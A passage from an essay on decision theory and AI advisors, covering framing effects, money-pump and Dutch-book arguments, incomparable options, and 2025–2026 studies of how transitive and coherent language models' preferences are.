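An ordinary advisor could face a similar problem. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss strikers unless at least half the staff join. A worker pastes in the union's letter and asks whether to take part. The letter's wording is evidence about what her colleagues will do, because they have all received it. If she had described the threat in her own words, her wording would not be evidence about them.

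Someone has to decide whether such descriptions are equivalent before anyone can test an advisor on them. Tversky and Kahneman left this to the decision maker's own reflection. With an AI advisor, the decision maker is the user, and neither the model nor whoever wrote the benchmark can decide this for her. She can say whether she cares only about keeping her job or also about her colleagues. But whoever writes the test has to state in both versions what happens in a tie and who has read the letter, because those are facts she can't settle by reflection.

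Fisher also objects to leaving the matter to reflection because comparing two descriptions side by side is a different task from reading one and choosing, and people may interpret the same words differently in each. They may read a number as exact in the comparison but as a minimum when it stands alone. Testers could avoid this problem by showing each description to a separate group and asking what they infer from it, as Leong and colleagues did with the basketball player. Two annotators who read both versions together can confirm that 60 and 40 add up to 100, but they are poorly placed to judge what a user who wrote only one version meant.

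## Transitivity and the argument from exploitation

Defenders of framing invariance rely mostly on the intuition that wording shouldn't matter, but defenders of transitivity also have an argument about money. Suppose Carla is choosing between three electricity tariffs. Tariff A is fully renewable and costs 60 euros a month, B is 80 percent renewable and costs 57, and C is 60 percent renewable and costs 54. She takes the greener of two tariffs if their prices are within 5 euros of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

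Carla is on tariff A, and a broker charges 1 euro for each switch.

| Switch | Why she accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | It saves 6 euros a month | 1 euro |
| C to B | It is greener, for 3 euros a month more | 2 euros |
| B to A | It is greener, for 3 euros a month more | 3 euros |

She is now back on A with 3 euros less, and the broker can offer her C again. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to someone with cyclic preferences, that leaves her where she began but poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a similar example, in which a dean charges a newly hired professor $20 for each exchange of contracts until the professor has paid $60 for the original contract. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational.

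### Seeing the trades coming

Carla could protect herself by thinking ahead. She can predict that if she accepts the second switch, to B, she will pay another euro to return to A and end up 3 euros down. Refusing it would leave her on C, 1 euro down, which she prefers. So she makes only the first switch, paying 1 euro for a tariff she likes better than the one she had.

Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the offers. The broker now tells Carla in advance that he will make up to three, and that he will leave as soon as she accepts one:

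1. Pay 1 euro and stay on A.
2. Switch to B for free.
3. Switch to C for free.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for free. But she knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with 1 euro less, and she prefers A even with 1 euro less. So because she thinks ahead, she pays 1 euro to keep what she already had. Gustafsson shows that a longer series can make her pay over a million dollars, as long as adding small sums to every option doesn't change her preferences.

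This version of the argument has six premises.

- **She would pay something.** If she prefers one option to another, there is some cost, perhaps tiny, that she would accept to get it.
- **She thinks ahead.** She predicts her later choices and takes them into account.
- **Only what she can still get matters.** Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on offers that have already gone.
- **Paying for nothing is irrational.** Nobody rational knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free.
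- **The offers are possible.** Someone could really make them in that order.
- **Rationality doesn't depend on luck.** If her preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational even if she never meets it.

The second premise assumes less than it seems to. In some earlier pumps, Carla had to trust herself to choose rationally even after making a mistake, which is a strong assumption. Here she accepts the first offer and the series ends, so she only has to trust her judgment at points she could reach without a mistake.

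### Holding to a plan

Carla could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then stick to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. This becomes difficult at the third offer, when she would rather have C than A. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she might resist.

She might act against her own preference, but Gustafsson considers this irrational, because her preferences already include everything she cares about. She might change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that C no longer tempts her. In that case she has escaped by giving up the cycle, and the argument's conclusion was that she should give it up. Or she might make herself unable to accept. But then she has an option that the original problem didn't include, and the broker could make it too expensive to use.

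On two more accounts, Carla cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being exploited, for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives her no reason to stick to it once her reasons for making it have gone, and that a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. On the last account, she follows a plan unless she prefers to depart from it, which doesn't help her because she does prefer to.

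The reply about changing her preferences is convincing, but the reply about acting against them is less so. A Carla who keeps her resolutions ends up a euro richer than one who reasons as Gustafsson says she should, which is awkward for an argument that treats the lost euro as the sign of irrationality. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by saying that paying may well be rational given Carla's preferences, and that the fault lies in those preferences.

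Other philosophers doubt that anyone can judge preferences from behaviour over time. For this reason, Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, sets out to rebut money-pump arguments, and holds that theories of practical rationality should evaluate single decisions. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the core requirements of standard decision theory have no good defence as general requirements of instrumental rationality (rationality in choosing means to one's ends). The premise that only what the agent can still get matters is probably the most disputed of the six.

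### Whether the options stay the same

Describing the options more fully removes some apparent cycles. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. If cowardly and innocent staying at home count as separate options, his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks innocent staying at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then cowardly staying at home.

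But anyone can redescribe the outcomes in any cycle this way. Carla could say that "A when I could have had C" is a different tariff from "A when I could have had B", and then no pattern of choices would be intransitive. Broome therefore counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that can justify a preference. Gustafsson similarly counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A person may reasonably care about cowardice, but the mere fact that C was on offer doesn't justify a preference unless Carla can say what difference it makes to her.

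Gustafsson's rule also answers the worry that some of the traveller's preferences can't be exploited. He can never face a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative", so a preference between those two seems safe. But he cares about cowardice, and he could face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home in which staying would not be cowardly. If he preferred mountaineering even then, his preferences would form a real cycle, and the broker could charge him for it.

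The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which what it is reasonable to choose depends on the other options available. A polite guest leaves the last apple, but takes one if there are two. An invitation to tea becomes less attractive if the host also offers cocaine, because the guest learns something about the host from that offer. Strictly, these choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not transitivity. But if such reasons are common, there may be no fixed ranking of each pair of options to test for transitivity.

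Redescription works here too, since taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Much of this also applies to Gustafsson's rule, because applying it requires a view about what is worth caring about. A cycle in an advisor's recommendations therefore counts against the advisor unless it had a reason to treat an option differently in different comparisons, such as something the user said about cowardice or manners.

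### Cycles in what is better

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" itself may form cycles. If they are right, an advisor that always told the truth about which of two options was better would sometimes have to break transitivity.

Their arguments use a spectrum of cases, such as a series of twenty possible futures. The first contains one year of agony, the second ten years of very slightly milder pain, the third a hundred years of pain slightly milder again, and so on, until the twentieth contains a faint headache that lasts ten billion billion years. Each future seems better than the next, because a slight reduction in pain doesn't make up for its lasting ten times as long. But many people also judge that the faint headache, however long it lasts, is better than the year of agony, so the twenty judgments form a cycle.

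The main reply, defended by Broome and others, is that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, as it is for "taller than". On this view at least one of the twenty judgments must be false, however plausible each one seems. Temkin rejects the comparison with height. He thinks the considerations relevant to comparing two outcomes can depend on which two they are, so that duration matters most when the outcomes are neighbours and intensity matters most when they are at opposite ends.

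If transitivity holds, the headache may really be worse, and people may fail to see this because nobody can imagine ten billion billion years. Or one of the steps may be wrong. Suppose there is a limit to how bad a faint pain can be in total, however long it lasts, and the limit is lower for fainter pains. Then at some point in the series, ten times as much of the milder pain is no longer worse. It is hard to say which step this is, but it is also hard to say which grain's removal stops a pile of sand from being a heap.

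We also have reason to distrust the judgments about neighbouring cases. Tversky's students, who overlooked small differences between neighbouring gambles, made the same pattern of choices with only a few dollars at stake. Gustafsson gives an even more modest example, in which someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Few people would conclude from this that coffee with one lump is in fact better than coffee with two, two better than three, and three better than one.

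None of this refutes Rachels and Temkin, but an advisor rarely has to decide whether they are right, because real choices seldom involve such lengths of time. It is more likely to face short spectra, such as a series of insurance policies, each slightly cheaper than the last and covering slightly less. If it compares only adjacent policies, it can lead a user step by step to one she would have refused at the start. Comparing the first policy with the last would show her the total difference in price and coverage.

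### Options that an advisor cannot rank

The pump works on strict cycles, but transitivity also rules out other patterns of preference. Suppose Carla preferred A to B and B to C, but was indifferent between A and C. Gustafsson deals with this case by making A a cent more expensive. If she was truly indifferent, she now prefers C to the more expensive A. She still prefers the more expensive A to B, as long as she preferred A to B by more than a cent, so she now has a strict cycle that the broker can exploit.

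This fails if she can't rank A and C at all. The earlier user choosing between two jobs shows why. She values a point of pay at two to three points of free time, and can't rank a bank job that scores 5 for pay and 5 for free time against a school job that scores 4 and 7.5. The school job wins by 15.5 to 15 at a rate of two, and the bank job wins by 20 to 19.5 at a rate of three. If the bank raises its pay enough to score 5.1, its job is clearly better than before. But at a rate of two it scores only 15.2, so it still isn't clearly better than the school job.

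Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If she had been indifferent between the two original jobs, any improvement to one would have made it the better choice, by transitivity. The improvement didn't, so she was not indifferent. Sceptics reply that one job may be better for her, or the two may be exactly equal, and she just doesn't know it. That is plausible for someone who hasn't thought much about her priorities, but less so for someone who has and still finds no exact rate at which she would trade pay for free time.

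An advisor that tells someone it can't rank two jobs violates completeness but not transitivity. Transitivity only determines what must follow from rankings the advisor has already made. If the advisor ranks neither job at least as high as the other, nothing follows from that pair.

An advisor can still break transitivity by declining to answer, as when it recommends A over B and B over C but says that A and C can't be compared. It can avoid this by recommending one option over another only when the first scores higher at every rate the user accepts. This rule will leave some pairs unranked, but it won't produce cycles, because if A beats B and B beats C at every rate between two and three, then A also beats C at every rate in that range.

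Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational too, using another pump. Suppose the user already has the bank job, and a recruiter makes her up to four offers, ending the series when she accepts one:

1. Keep the bank job and pay 1 euro.
2. Keep the bank job and pay 2 euros.
3. Take the school job.
4. Take the school job and pay 1 euro.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she can't rank the jobs and a difference of 1 euro doesn't change that. So refusing the third offer might leave her with the school job and 1 euro less, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the school job. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the school job and the bank job with 2 euros less, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer is therefore risky in the same way, so she accepts it and pays 1 euro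 to keep a job she already had.

She can avoid being exploited by never accepting anything worse than something she has already refused. Having refused the school job when it was free, she won't pay 1 euro for it, and having refused to pay 1 euro for the bank job, she won't pay 2. She will end up with one of the jobs and pay nothing. Gustafsson's premises exclude this rule because it depends on offers that are no longer available, so the dispute is again about whether only the options she still has matter. An advisor could follow the rule easily if it kept a record of what its user had refused.

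The well-known theorems about expected utility don't settle the dispute. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Savage's theorem, for example, identifies which preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility, but isn't about exploitation. The case for completeness therefore depends on arguments like the recruiter's, which need more premises than the argument against cycles. That is a good reason to let an advisor say it can't rank two options.

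### When the user pays

An advisor has no electricity bill and can't lose money, and it may not have preferences either. *Are language models rational?* (2024) discusses the objection that a model trained on incoherent text should be expected to have incoherent beliefs, and holds that it can be answered. For an advisor, the answer can simply be that if it recommends C over A, B over C and A over B, and Carla follows its advice, she pays 3 euros for nothing, whatever is happening inside the model.

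But this argument differs from Gustafsson's. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in arguments of that kind as a clever bookie who knows no more than the victim, and Gustafsson agrees that losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. Carla may ask her three questions in separate conversations, months apart. The broker knows that the advisor has already sent her from A to C, but an advisor that keeps no record of the conversations lacks this information. So her loss doesn't prove that the advisor was irrational. Without a record, though, the advisor can't protect her by thinking ahead, and the crude pump with three switches will work.

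The premise about luck doesn't carry over well. Gustafsson says the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, since one possible pump is enough to make them irrational. But someone deciding whether to impose a requirement on advisors has to know how likely the bad effects are. Money pumps are a minor danger for individual people, because an exploiter would have to discover each victim's cycle separately. With a popular advisor, a seller could easily ask thousands of questions to search for cycles, then use any it found on every customer who relies on the advisor. Carla could also lose money without any exploiter, if honest suppliers charge a fee for switching.

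She has some protection because she makes the final decision and may notice that she is back on her old tariff. This doesn't help if the cost is spread over several people. Suppose three users want the same things from a tariff, and one is on A, one on B and one on C. The advisor moves the first to C, the second to A and the third to B. Between them they have the same three tariffs as before and 3 euros less, but no user has returned to an old tariff, so giving the advisor a memory of each user's past conversations would not reveal the problem.

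Advice can be transitive and still be bad. An advisor that always recommended the most expensive tariff would be transitive, and no broker could take its users' money by exploiting cycles in its recommendations. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, makes the same point about the stronger axioms of expected utility theory: a model that satisfies them acts on some well-defined beliefs and goals, but "both could be terrible".

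### Pumps and Dutch books against language models

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) applied these thought experiments to language models. According to Andrews, they observed that intransitive preferences in the models' answers could be exploited directly with money pumps, and incoherent probabilities with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, although each bet looks fair given the victim's own probabilities. The idea goes back to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

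In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave a 40.00 percent chance that a share would fall slightly the next day, a 38.33 percent chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67 percent chance that it would do one or the other. The first two figures add up to only 78.33 percent. If bets on these three outcomes are priced according to the model's probabilities and each pays a third of a dollar, a bettor who buys the first two and sells the third makes about 1.1 cents whatever the share does, because the payouts cancel.

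They tested 15 models this way, asking each question in a separate session to mimic users who share no context. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 percent of the money staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 percent against Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody could trade with the models, so these profits measure incoherence, not real losses.

Dutch books can expose a framing effect, although they concern probabilities, which the three requirements for advisors don't mention. A test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model attaches its probabilities to events or to their descriptions. If an advisor gives a startup a 60 percent chance of succeeding and a 50 percent chance of not failing, and the two mean the same thing, a bettor can make a sure profit by buying the bet on not failing and selling the bet on succeeding.

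Chadwick and colleagues used post-processing, which corrects a model's answers after it gives them and leaves the model itself unchanged. For probabilities, the adjustment can be small. In the share example, raising each of the first two figures by about 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount removes the Dutch book.

Any such correction to a cycle has to reverse at least one comparison, and transitivity doesn't determine which. Reversing the preference for C over A puts A first, reversing B over C puts C first, and reversing A over B puts B first. All three corrections stop the pump, but each gives Carla a different tariff. The developer needs some other reason to choose between them, such as how strongly the model favoured each option or, better, what Carla says when the advisor shows her all three tariffs together. The correction also has to account for all three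 comparisons. If Carla asks about A and C in March and about B and C in June, the advisor has to settle on an order before it answers in March, or remember in June what it told her.

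## Whether language models' choices can be put in a single order

Before correcting a cycle in an advisor's recommendations, a developer has to check that it isn't due to chance. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose an advisor ranks Carla's tariffs A, B, C, but follows that ranking only 70 percent of the time when it compares two of them. If Carla asks about each pair once, the chance that it recommends A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15 percent. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 6 percent. About one user in five would therefore get cyclic advice from an advisor with a consistent ranking, compared with one in four if the advisor chose at random.

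Carla loses the same amount of money whether the cycle comes from chance or from a stable preference. A chance cycle disappears if the advisor always gives its most common answer, but the developer can break a stable cycle only by reversing one of the comparisons.

### Three tests for choices that vary

To tell the two apart, researchers measure how often a model chooses each option and test the percentages. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use three tests:

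- The majority test requires a single order that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. Tversky held his students to this standard.
- The nine-in-ten test requires a single order that the model follows at least 90 percent of the time on every pair.
- The mixture test allows the model to switch between orders, like the professor who always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom, as long as each order is transitive.

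Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another, except that any model that passes the nine-in-ten test also passes the majority test.

| x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority | Nine-in-ten | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
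| 100% | 100% | 90% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The choices in the third row form a cycle because the model picks z over x 60 percent of the time. Like the professor's totals, they still pass the mixture test. The choices in the last row are very orderly but fail the test, because the first two percentages minus the third come to more than 100. A model also fails if it chooses x over y and y over z 99.9 percent of the time and x over z 99 percent of the time, though its users would hardly notice this much smaller departure.

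In 2025 Song and colleagues applied the majority and mixture tests to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using Tversky's gambles and two newer sets. They collected 60,000 choices. Of 600 statistical comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them on the mixture test. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven came from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

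The untuned models may have passed both tests because they had no preferences about the gambles. A model that guesses will choose each option about half the time, which is enough to pass. Some of the untuned models rambled when asked to choose, so the team restricted every answer to a single token (a word or part of a word).

### Ranking seven wrongs

Wasson and colleagues gave five newer models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour and asked which behaviour was morally worse. Each behaviour violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. One group of seven includes a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), a morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body (sanctity), and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

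There were six such groups, arranged by severity. Each model compared all 21 pairs in each group twice, with the order of the descriptions reversed the second time, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. The team read the probability that each model gave to "1" and to "2" as the first token of its answer, so they didn't have to repeat the questions.

| Model | Majority | Nine-in-ten | Mixture |
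|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

A 60 percent pass rate on the majority test is far better than chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them are transitive, so a model that answered at random would pass about once in 416 sets. Most of the failures were also small. Seven options contain 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one group fails the whole set, but 15 of the 24 failed sets had only one cycle. Over all 60 sets, the models' majority choices formed cycles in 39 of the 2,100 groups of three, or just under 2 percent.

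The order of presentation had a larger effect. Reversing the pairs changed the ranking or which choices formed cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group (87 percent). In eight, it changed whether the model passed the majority test. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result both ways in three of its six groups. In the group with the squirrel, Grok first ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven acts and the bake sale as the least bad. With the pairs reversed, running over the squirrel was second worst and the bake sale was third least bad, after cancelling a blind date and coming home after curfew.

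A transitivity test can miss this kind of fault. A model that always picks the first option shown would recommend whichever tariff Carla mentioned first, yet it could pass all three tests with a perfect score. Suppose a tester lists seven options and, in each pair, first shows the one nearer the top of the list. The model will rank the options in the order of the list and pass. If the tester reverses every pair, the model will pass again with the opposite ranking.

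Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models and read each answer before the model could reason. A working advisor usually writes at least a few sentences, and often reasons at length first, so its final recommendation may differ from its most likely first token. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide token probabilities.

### What averaging hides

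Researchers often average a model's answers over different wordings, orders or examples before they test them. This removes some accidental effects, but it can also remove a cycle. Suppose the same three options produce these choices under two presentation orders:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 65% |

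Each user gets the model's choices for the order in which she lists her options, not the average across orders. A user who listed them in the first order would get a cycle, even though the averages suggest a model that ranks x first, y second and z third, with some noise.

Wasson and colleagues found this effect in their own data. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority and the mixture tests. The four averaged rankings were very similar, with physical harm always worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. Gemini's averaged choices passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 sets had. According to the paper's abstract, the averaged rankings match no individual set, but the detailed results contain one exception. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave both times for the group with the squirrel.

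Averaging can also create a cycle, as it did with the professor's meeting places. A developer who saw only the averages might try to fix a cycle that no user had encountered.

### Larger models and utility functions

The best-known evidence that language models have orderly preferences comes from averaged answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and averaged the answers.

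They then fitted a utility function that allows for uncertainty. Each outcome gets an average utility and a spread, and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other outcome's, and moves back towards one half as the spreads grow. Because the outcome with the higher average is chosen more than half the time, choices that follow this formula always pass the majority test.

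The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, including on pairs the team had held back. Larger models' choices also formed cycles less often, in under 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

That figure is very different from Wasson and colleagues' finding that 40 percent of sets failed the majority test, in large part because theirs counts sets instead of triples. Under 2 percent of triples in the moral comparisons were cycles. The choice of options probably explains some of the rest. Three outcomes drawn from a list of 500 will often be far apart in value, and few models will choose inconsistently between a parrot and a child's life. Wasson and colleagues grouped acts of similar severity, which makes cycles more likely.

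The two teams disagree more deeply about the effect of option order. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that even the best models sometimes chose "A" whichever option it stood for. They interpret this as expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better. That supports their interpretation, although averaging would cancel a bias towards one position whatever its cause.

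Even if they are right, this is a poor way for an advisor to express indifference. If the advisor answers "A", a user who can't rank two jobs gets what looks like a real recommendation, but she would have got the opposite one if she had typed the jobs in the other order.

A utility function that fits forced choices may also fail to predict what a model does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with the fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but the ranking still fails to predict many replies.

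### Stronger and weaker versions of an option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test whether preferences of this kind extend to new cases. They think anyone who trusts a model has to assume that its preferences do. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which with the original form a ladder of seven versions that differ in one feature. The instructions were to vary quality, such as from a poor generator to an excellent one, and not number, such as from one generator to five.

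Suppose a model prefers an average generator to a week's holiday, and an excellent generator to an average one. By transitivity, it should also prefer the excellent generator to the holiday. More generally, improving an option should never make it do worse against the same alternative.

People revised some of the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, then checked that each step was a real improvement. This left 100 of the original 146 ladders. The team compared every version with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. This gave each model 3,000 sequences of seven win rates, one sequence for each pairing of a ladder with an alternative. A sequence passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

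| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

These are the six models that the team tested both with and without reasoning mode, in which a model works through the problem in text before it answers. Over all 16 configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average, so misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain the failures. Models that preferred the excellent generator to the average one sometimes chose it over the holiday less often than they chose the average one over the holiday.

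Larger models didn't always do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones might make their preferences more coherent, but they didn't test this.

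The pass rates are hard to compare with a rate of cycles because the ladder test is much stricter than the majority test. A sequence fails if a better version wins 19 times out of 20 and a worse one wins all 20, even though the model still strongly prefers both to the alternative. Most of the falls in win rate seem to have been small compared with the overall trend, since a curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93 percent of the variation on average. The results show that the strength of a model's preferences is less orderly than their direction, which is consistent with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found.

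The test is also easy to pass by ignoring the ladder, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model responds to improvements. A model that always chooses the holiday, whatever the generator is like, has seven win rates of zero and no falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its average win rates were notably flat, with a clear upward trend in only 58 percent of its sequences. This may be reasonable if most of the alternatives were far better or far worse than anything on the ladder.

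### What reasoning changes

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by almost nine points. The three versions of GPT-5.4 gained by far the most, and even the smallest of them scored higher with reasoning than either larger one did without it. Some of the improvement may come from flatter sequences, because all three GPT-5.4 models showed a clear upward trend less often when they reasoned.

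Reasoning helped least on the subjects where the models were least consistent. They passed 38 percent of sequences about personal freedom without reasoning and 39 percent with it. For sequences about life and species, the pass rate was 68 percent without reasoning and 89 percent with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training texts contain real disagreement about subjects such as freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce it. The evidence for this is thin, because only three of the 100 ladders concern personal freedom and only one concerns religion.

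Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from several families on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms that together imply expected utility theory. To test completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a changed answer as a violation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues read the same behaviour as indifference. Continuity requires that if someone prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M. To test it, the team offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.

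Models with reasoning on satisfied the axioms more often than models without it, across families and sizes. But for continuity and independence, the team told the models to maximize their monetary gain. Given that goal, the answer follows from arithmetic, which reasoning is known to improve. Better scores on those two axioms are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has stable preferences when nobody gives it a goal. The transitivity questions are more informative because some of them left the goal open. An example is whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or to stay silent and let the person die.

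Reasoning can also produce a justification for a bad choice. Tak and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as a frightened person and asked whether it was morally better to save one life for certain or to take an action that would save either three lives or five. The action saves more lives whatever happens. The model calculated that the action would save 3.5 lives on average, reasoned that a frightened person would prefer certainty, and chose to save one.

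### One order or several

If a model's choices don't fit a single order, they might still come from several orders that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that they often do. They compare a language model to a parliament because it learns from millions of writers who disagree, and a vote can produce a cycle even when each voter's preferences are transitive.

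The team tested seven open models, several of which reason before they answer. The newest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, came out in the first half of 2026. Each model compared every pair within each of four 50-item lists, choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The team used four versions of the instructions and presented each pair in both orders.

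They first tested for a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Violations were more common than random variation around a single ranking would produce, even when the team held the instructions and the presentation order fixed. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

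Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single order can explain the choices, however noisy the model is. Their conclusion holds only if the noise is the same for every option. Suppose an advisor is sure that surgery is better for Ana than radiation, but knows very little about a drug trial. It might choose surgery over radiation every time, radiation over the trial 54 percent of the time, and surgery over the trial 58 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, because 58 is less than 100. But the advisor still has one clear order and is just uncertain about the trial. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving each outcome its own spread. A cycle like GPT-OSS's is much stronger evidence against a single order.

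The team then fitted a model that assumes several orders and some random guessing, and tested it on choices between pairs it hadn't seen. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single order did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Describing Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one order for the dilemmas, the cities and the half-lives, but about three for the jokes. Describing those of DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons before it answers, took almost five for the dilemmas.

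This is compatible with the low pass rate on Wasson and colleagues' mixture test, because the two teams tested different things. Wasson and colleagues tested whether some mixture of orders could reproduce a model's percentages exactly, which is very demanding when the percentages are close to 0 or 100. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single order, which it can do without being exactly right. Their fitted model also leaves out instructions and presentation order, so some of its orders may be effects of wording or position. They acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the separate orders by any independent method.

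On factual questions, having several orders is a sign of confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. A developer can correct this with census figures. There are no such reference figures for the moral dilemmas, and a model can become consistent on them by adopting one side of a real disagreement. When people answered the same dilemmas, one order accounted for 59 percent of choices and mostly protected children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26 percent and protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single order resembles the first. An advisor built on it would give steadier answers to these dilemmas than one that switched between the two orders, but it would never give the answer the minority prefers.

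## Irrelevant anchors and when a number should be ignored

An advisor can rank every option in a stable order and still misjudge an amount because of another number in the conversation. Suppose Maria asks what a used car is worth in a message that includes the number 6,000. Whether that number should affect the answer depends on where it came from and what she wants to know.

| Source of the number 6,000 | "What is this car worth?" | "Which car should I buy?" |
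|---|---|---|
| The advert's reference number | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| A valuation guide | Strong evidence | Helps to judge the price |
| The seller's asking price | Weak evidence | The most she would have to pay |
| Her budget | Irrelevant, unless she based it on prices she had seen | Rules out dearer cars |

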